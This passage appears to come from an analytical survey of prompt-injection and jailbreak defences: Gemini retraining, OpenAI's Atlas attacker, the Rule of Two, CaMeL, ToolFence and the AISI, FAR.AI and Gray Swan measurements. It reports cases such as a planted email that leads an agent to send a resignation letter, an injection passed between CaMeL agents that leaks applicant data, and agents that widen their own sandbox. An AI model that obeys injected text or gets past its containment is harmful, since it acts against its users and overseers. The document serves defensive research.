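Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used five tools that were absent from the retraining data. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only this test.

But a new search doesn't always find the best attack. In earlier tests of eight defences added to Gemini 2.0, injections developed against the undefended model did better than newly developed ones in 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback without making the model safe. A thorough retest should include both old attacks and a new search.

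The comparison between the two Gemini models doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Shi and colleagues think this probably helped the attacks written in ordinary language, in which case the retraining had a larger effect than the table shows. But they used the same three attack methods to create the training data and to test the result, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the model would resist other methods. They also tested the model without the safeguards in Google's products. They call retraining necessary but not sufficient.

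In the calendar test, a warning protected Gemini better than retraining did. When the developers followed the untrusted text with an instruction not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning could also stop Gemini from giving a passport number to a travel agent even when the user asked it to. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning works in their test because the attack is simple, requiring only one extra tool call, and that it might fail against longer attacks.

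### An attacker trained for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar programme for the company's browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The model can test an attack in a simulator, which returns a record of the agent's actions and reasoning. It can then revise the attack and try again. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

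In one example, the trained attacker planted an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the planted email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI says the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

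OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had discovered and released that version to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve monitoring and the instructions given to the model. However, OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI also did not report a new search for attacks on the finished version, though it may well have run one, since it says it continuously trains updated agents against its best attacker.

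Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, who doubts that this approach solves the underlying problem. Eriksen argues that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't establish what an agent may do or whose instructions it should follow. The resignation example supports him. Training can make the agent less likely to obey the planted email, but blocking it from sending email while it wrote an out-of-office reply would have prevented the resignation.

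### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest way to limit an agent is to remove one of the abilities that an attacker needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the three conditions for data theft in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) into a design rule. An agent may have no more than two of the following properties in one session, unless a person supervises it or the developer has another reliable check:

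- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Willison's third condition covers only sending information out, whereas Meta's rule also covers an agent that deletes files.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant that reads new messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Because it has all three properties, a spam email could make it forward private messages to an attacker. The developer could let it read email only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real data, or require a person to approve each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. Each change prevents the theft but makes the assistant less useful. If it read only trusted senders, for example, it could not summarise an enquiry from a new customer.

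The rule doesn't depend on how the attacker phrases the injection, so new wording alone won't make it obsolete, but new tools and wider permissions can. A developer who adds a calendar tool may overlook that it can send invitations to outsiders, or may miss an ability that already exists, such as the automatic image loading that EchoLeak exploited. The rule also counts properties within a single session, but an injection that an agent saves as a note can return in a later session that appears to contain no untrusted input.

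Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor who noted that attacks can work with only two properties, calls both rules useful for limiting damage but not complete defences. An agent that reads web pages and fills in forms might have no private data, but an injection could still make it send spam. An agent that reads private email and can't send anything could give its user a false summary. Meta anticipated some of this criticism. It promises only that its rule will prevent the most serious consequences, and it lists misinformation among the harms the rule doesn't prevent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel also described agents whose own output changed the boundaries of their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. Such an agent may regain a property its developer thought they had removed.

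David C recommends a related principle, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do. This is easy to check for one email, but harder for a summary that combines messages from a stranger, a colleague and the chief executive.

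### Asking the user

Many useful tasks need all three properties, and for these Meta usually recommends human approval. Atlas asks for confirmation before certain important actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. If the user had read the resignation letter before the agent sent it, the attack would almost certainly have failed.

But people get used to approving requests. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) cites evidence that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, and Meta warns that users may confirm a request blindly. If someone is asked to approve 50 actions a day and one in 5,000 is malicious, they will see a malicious request about once every 100 days, after approving thousands of legitimate ones. Asking for approval therefore becomes less effective through habit, even if the attacks and the software stay the same.

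Careful reading doesn't always help either. A resignation letter is obviously wrong when the user asked for an out-of-office reply. But if the user asked the agent to pay a bill, the attacker can change only the account number, and the request will look almost exactly as the user expects. To judge it, the user would need to know whether the number came from the bill or from another message.

Users might give each permission request more attention if there were fewer of them, but the system would then have to decide which actions are safe to take without asking. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several of its plans in 2026. Auto mode lets the agent continue with fewer permission requests, which reduces fatigue but makes safety depend more on the automatic checks.

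### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, checks where information came from before an agent uses it. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of having a planning model choose which tools to use without ever reading untrusted text, while a separate "quarantined" model reads that text but can't use tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, CaMeL's plan might be:

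```
notes    = find_notes("latest meeting")
title    = extract("title of requested document", notes)
address  = extract("Bob's address", notes)
document = open_file(title)
send(document, address)
```

1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes this program. It has not seen the notes.

2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the notes and stores them. It labels them with their source and with who may read them.

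3. The quarantined model extracts the title and the address. The interpreter records that both came from the notes, so they carry the same labels.

4. The interpreter opens the document, which has its own list of permitted readers.

5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the operator's rules. If Bob's address is already trusted, it can send the document without asking. If the address is unfamiliar, it can block the email or ask the user.

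Suppose an attacker has added two instructions to the notes, one to delete all the user's files and one that gives the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model might treat both as genuine. The first instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files and the notes can't add one. The second can put the attacker's address in the `address` variable. If separating the two models were the only defence, the assistant would then send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's final check can stop this, because the address came from untrusted notes and isn't on the trusted list.

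An ordinary sandbox would not make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. The paper therefore treats CaMeL's checks on individual tool calls as an addition to sandboxing.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the extracted information is true. An attacker could change the document title, and Bob would receive the wrong file if he had permission to read it. If the plan contains a choice, such as accepting or declining an invitation, a false statement in an email can also influence which option the program takes. Retraining the quarantined model could help here, so retraining can complement CaMeL.

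### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. "Comparable" seems too favourable, because in later tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL usually reduced task completion more than the other systems did.

Some of that loss comes from planning in advance. Li and colleagues describe a website that emails the user a login code and explains where to enter it. To log in, the agent must follow instructions from outside text, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. A plan can also omit a legitimate step, such as searching another folder for a file, that becomes necessary only after the agent has read something. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers that openly accepts this limitation. Its designs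 prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for better security.

CaMeL is also slow. On the tasks Li and colleagues timed, its running overhead was 12.95×, compared with 1.63× for their own system, ToolFence. If these are multiples of the normal running time, a ten-second task would take about 130 seconds with CaMeL and 16 with ToolFence. ToolFence writes permissions from the user's request and checks each action and its details against them. If a necessary permission is missing, a separate language model can grant it. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero and reduced ordinary task completion by two percentage points. But the separate model can grant the wrong permissions, so safety again depends partly on a model's judgement.

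Agents that operate a computer screen pose a similar problem, because they must see the screen to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan in advance, including branches for what it might see. A separate check stops the task if it finds signs that an attacker has manipulated the screen. The plan stays fixed, but the check still has to detect the attack.

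Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date. If an operator trusts every address in the company's contact list, adding outside contractors to the list later creates a new risk. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks a rule only when the agent calls a tool, so it can't easily require that every ticket the agent opens is eventually closed. Their extension checks the plan before it runs and has the planning model repair any violation, but it may reject safe plans because it considers some sequences of steps that would never occur.

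CaMeL's protection can also fail when a company connects several protected agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent retrieved the applicants from a database that contained an injection. The coordinator correctly treated this material as untrusted, but included it in its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the injection as an instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

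The researchers had left out CaMeL's rules about where data may go because they were testing whether injected text could change the plan. A rule against emailing outside addresses would have stopped this leak. But the attack shows that data one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as a trusted request. The remedy is to send instructions and data separately and keep both labelled.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. The 0.2% should not reassure an operator much, since an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the remedy reduced usefulness, but only modestly for the strongest models. Better models may therefore make these restrictions more practical, whereas a better attacking model can make a retrained defence easier to break.

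### Can prompt injection be solved?

OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both doubt that anyone can completely solve prompt injection, although neither claims to have proved this. David C's argument for the NCSC is about current language models.

OpenAI expects repeated attacks and repairs to keep making injection harder and more expensive. It wants users eventually to trust an agent as they would a capable colleague who understands security. David C of the NCSC puts more weight on limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, and advises against using a language model at all if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI also uses such limits, and the NCSC also recommends making attacks harder, so they differ mainly in emphasis. For an agent that can transfer money, David C's emphasis is safer, because no published result from a retraining programme comes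 close to ruling out a successful attack.

CaMeL's developers don't claim to have solved the problem either. According to Willison, they acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain the rules and may tire of approving actions. CaMeL offers a narrower guarantee that untrusted text can't add steps to a single agent's plan, provided the interpreter works correctly. A company can rely on that guarantee for a suitable task without waiting for a model that never mistakes data for instructions.

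David C worries that companies won't design their systems this way soon enough. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the method was first described, because many websites had adopted databases without protecting them. Better defaults eventually made such attacks rare. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

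## Whether safeguards are getting harder to break

Retraining, classifiers and limits on tools all cost money, and companies say these measures make attacks harder. Testing that claim requires attacking older and newer systems and comparing the effort each takes. The few people who have done this used different attacks, budgets and scoring methods.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The most direct comparison is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025 after two years of testing. AISI's experts attacked two leading systems released six months apart and timed how long they took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The older system took 10 minutes and the newer one more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

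Better safeguards may explain only part of the increase. The experts found and used an attack on the older system that was already public, but they had to invent one for the newer system. If someone had published a working attack on the newer system the day before the test, the experts might have broken it in minutes instead of seven hours, even with the same safeguards.

The experts also had six more months of practice by the second test, which should have made them faster, so the real improvement could be larger than 40-fold. But the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. If the second company had already fixed the weaknesses these testers tend to look for, other attackers might have found its system easier to break.

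Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the domains companies defend most heavily. Seven hours is also only a long working day for an expert, although AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

By the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In February 2026, AISI's automated attack broke newer classifiers too.

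Progress was much slower elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems, and that models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI compared companies in July 2026 by running the same attacks on each company's flagship model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. Each attack had a core technique that carried the harmful request, such as a role-play. It could also include extra elements, such as a false claim of authority, one method of encoding the text and a fixed follow-up message. A program chose 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

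The researchers tested the combinations in three stages because running every combination on every request would have cost too much. They began with eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a combination succeeded on at least half of a domain's eight requests, they tried it on 24 more. If it succeeded on at least half of those too, they ran it on all 72 requests in the domain, and they counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

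| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a jailbreak for it at about $24 for cyber requests alone. These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

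The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. None of the 1,000 random combinations tested was a universal jailbreak, but the true rate could still be as high as about four in a thousand. The test can't show whether the real cost is slightly above $14,000 or a thousand times higher.

The counts of zero may also leave out jailbreaks that worked on most requests. People who checked a sample of 600 answers found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that error rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal.

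A more serious limitation is that the test was static. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, including AISI's automated attack, because they cost too much to run on this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems. Gleave reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed elsewhere, when a universal jailbreak got it to help with cyberattacks. Its zero means only that it withstood FAR.AI's collection of common techniques, though Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse against them.

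The researchers also ran the same attacks on three slightly older models. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the test can't show whether those models' successors are stronger.

The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many or more, and random search found more on it overall. A newer release is therefore not necessarily harder to break. Timm and colleagues write that the best safeguards they tested appear to result from more than a year of work on layered defences.

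### Newer models in late 2026

Companies have since released newer models, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for several of them. It estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed:

| Model | Date of Gray Swan's report | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
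| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures can't be used to update FAR.AI's prices, because 3% of attempts might succeed, scattered over many requests, without any one method working on most of those requests. The figures also don't show whether Google has caught up since Gemini 3.1 Pro, because nobody has published results for both Gemini models on the same test with the same attacks. iAfrica reports that the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

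In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attack attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At 0.3%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts, if the attempts were independent. A practised attacker would presumably need fewer, because the 0.3% rate includes attempts by people who never succeeded.

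Safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early variant of the model with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off. The variant rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had been much more likely to refuse at the same stage. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every request.

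Ordinary users would not have noticed the problem, because every variant refused when OpenAI's full safeguards were on. But an attacker who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness, which is a good reason to also test each layer separately.

### Capability and robustness

Results from the Agent Security Challenge, a competition AISI ran with Gray Swan, suggest that better models are not automatically harder to attack, so safeguards may not improve without special effort. AISI selected attacks from the competition and compared their average success rate on each model with the model's score on the science test GPQA. The relationship was very weak ($R^2$ = 0.097).

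$R^2$ measures how much a straight line improves on simply guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the measured robustness of model $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the average for all models, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the line's prediction from the model's GPQA score. A value of 1 means the line predicts every model's robustness perfectly, and 0 means it predicts no better than the average.

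At 0.097, the line removes just under 10% of the squared error. The typical error falls by only about 5%, because it depends on the square root of the squared error. If guessing the average was usually wrong by 10 percentage points, a guess based on the GPQA scores would still be wrong by about 9.5.

Differences in safety work complicate this comparison, as they do Panfilov and colleagues' results, so capability may still have some effect. But a company choosing a model shouldn't assume that the most capable one is also the most secure.

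F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, found a similar pattern in July. The latest flagship models scored between about 38% and 53% on capability, while their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. When F5 Labs added newer models a month later, Fable 5 ranked highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest. FAR.AI had also found those two at opposite extremes, so Grok's poor result is less likely to be due to a peculiarity of either test.

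### Prompt injection figures from 2025 and 2026

Developers also publish figures for prompt injection, but few of these figures are directly comparable. The table lists them in rough order of date, with one independent result at the end. The Gemini 2 figures come from Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and Google's other figures come from Kurakin and colleagues. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's result, which the table shows as a failure rate.

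| Date | System | Attack success rate | Conditions | Comparable with the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | Best email found by the TAP method, product safeguards off | – |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | The same | Yes |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99% | Group of AI agents, 320 tries per scenario, product safeguards off | No, new test and stronger attacker |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94% | The same | Yes |
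| 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | The same | Yes |
| 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | The same | Yes |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.5% | AgentDojo, 25 queries, different attacking model, product safeguards on | No, new test and added safeguards |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | OpenAI's own test of indirect injection | No, different company and test |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's test, 15 attacks | No, independent test |

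Only two comparisons in the table show a change in the models themselves, from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 and from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Argon. Attack success rates fell in both, but both cover the same company. Across the whole table, Gemini appears to lose all its 2025 gains in 2026 because it faced a much stronger attacker, and then to become almost immune, mostly because the tests were easier.

OpenAI's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it covers. If a single attempt succeeds 2.87% of the time, 15 independent attempts would succeed about 35% of the time, and GPT-6 Sol would be far weaker than Argon on Gray Swan's measure. If 2.87% is already the success rate over 15 attempts, the two models would look about equal. Cross also gives a score of 99.99% for direct injection, which is a poor guide to how an agent would handle a stranger's email.

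PromptArmor, which sells protection against attacks, claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but iAfrica reports that attackers in Gray Swan's tests compromised Carbon 2.5% of the time.

### The missing experiment

A better test would run every attack from several years against every defence from the same years, with the same budget, and put the results in a grid. The grid below uses the closest published figures for prompt injection, all for models without added defences. The 2024 attack is AgentDojo's standard template, the 2025 attack is the search that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo, and the 2026 attack is Kurakin and colleagues' group of agents.

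| | 2024 attack | 2025 attack | 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | GPT-4o: 47.7% | No matching test | No matching test |
| 2025 model | GPT-5 Mini: 0% | GPT-5 Mini: 75% | No matching test |
| 2026 model | No matching test | No matching test | Gemini 4 Argon: 34% |

Each row of the table shows how well a fixed defence holds up as attacks improve, and the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini rises from 0% to 75%. The columns show whether newer defences stop an old attack, and the template's success rate falls from 47.7% to 0%. Someone could therefore quote the table selectively to argue either that safeguards are failing or that they are improving.

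The diagonal from top left to bottom right compares each year's defence with attacks from the same year. Its values are 47.7%, 75% and 34%, but they don't form a trend that shows whether defenders are keeping up, because the tests differed. The template had one attempt per case, the search had up to 800 queries, and the agents had 320 tries at different scenarios. The models also came from two companies.

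Kurakin and colleagues' tests of one Gemini model against another form a small grid of the right kind, covering a much shorter period. After 150 tries, the attack success rates were:

| Target | Attacker on Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker on Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% |

The closest this test comes to matching models with attackers of their own time is Gemini 3.7 Flash against the older attacker, where the attack success rate was 21%, and Argon against itself, where it was 13%. Defence kept up with attack in this test and may have gained slightly, but with 100 scenarios, a difference of eight percentage points could easily be chance. Argon also differs from the Flash models in more than its date, so better safeguards may not be the reason for the improvement.

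For jailbreaks, AISI's two timings lie on the diagonal, because the experts could use any method available when they tested each system. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.3 and 4.5 form part of a column. Rows are harder to fill for commercial systems. A company can change its classifiers at any time and eventually withdraws its old models, so an outsider may be unable to try a 2026 attack on a 2024 product. A testing institute would need companies to preserve each release with all its safeguards. That would be expensive, and the companies would have to keep the most vulnerable versions secure.

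### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

A grid of success rates would still give equal weight to a jailbreak that yields a common hacking script and one that yields a new way into a bank. The Frontier Model Forum tried to separate such cases in November 2026 with version 1.0 of its framework for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Business Standard lists the framework's four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. They resemble the factors in Anthropic's draft scale.

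Suppose anyone can find a jailbreak in an afternoon, but it produces only what a free scanning tool already does. It would score up to three for each kind of ease and zero for capability gain. Another might take a specialist several weeks to find but get the model to write attacks that no public tool can match. It would score low for ease of discovery and high for capability gain. Developers could fix the second jailbreak first, even if people used the first far more often.

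Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. A single level is easier to report, but separate scores are better for tracking changes over time. A fall in the average score for ease of discovery would suggest that jailbreaks were getting harder to find, while a fall in the score for capability gain might only mean that public tools had improved.

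Published scores would still be incomplete. They would cover only jailbreaks that someone has found and reported, so a company could look safer by discouraging reports. Because there are only four grades, two jailbreaks that took very different amounts of work could receive the same score. Developers also have a reason to score their own failures leniently, as the dispute over Fable 5 suggests. The Forum has asked for comments by 21 December 2026 and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

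### Models that anyone can download

Developers of *open-weight models* publish the models' parameters, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. Someone who wants to misuse such a model can leave out the classifiers and cheaply remove its trained refusals with basic techniques, and no provider can close their account. The developer can release a safer version later but can't recall or repair the copies that people already have. The UK AI Security Institute has therefore seen much less progress in defending open-weight models against misuse, even in experimental academic work.

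Prompt injection is different, because the person who runs the model is usually trying to protect it. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model can retrain it, add filters or restrict its tools. But it has to do this work itself, and many companies will use the model as released, so the released model's own resistance to attack is important. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers compromised Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 64.7% of the time.

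Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in capability. If that gap holds for a dangerous skill, a perfectly defended closed model would keep the skill from attackers for only about that long. The delay still gives governments and companies time to prepare, for example by repairing software flaws before attackers can use a model to find them. By August 2026, F5 Labs was reporting that the capability gap was narrowing but the security gap had not changed.

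FAR.AI's method shows how easy it is to get dangerous answers from an open-weight model. To judge whether a closed model had given real help, Timm and colleagues needed examples of harmful answers, which they got from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The jailbroken copy also wrote many of the harmful requests. They did not check whether the answers would work in practice.

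One possible safeguard that remains after a model's release is to keep certain dangerous material out of its training data, so that the model never learns some harmful skills. AISI has seen early evidence that this can work without damaging useful skills, but considers it unclear how precise or effective the method is. Someone who has the missing material could also try to teach it to the model later, so the method would be most useful against people who don't already know where to find the material.
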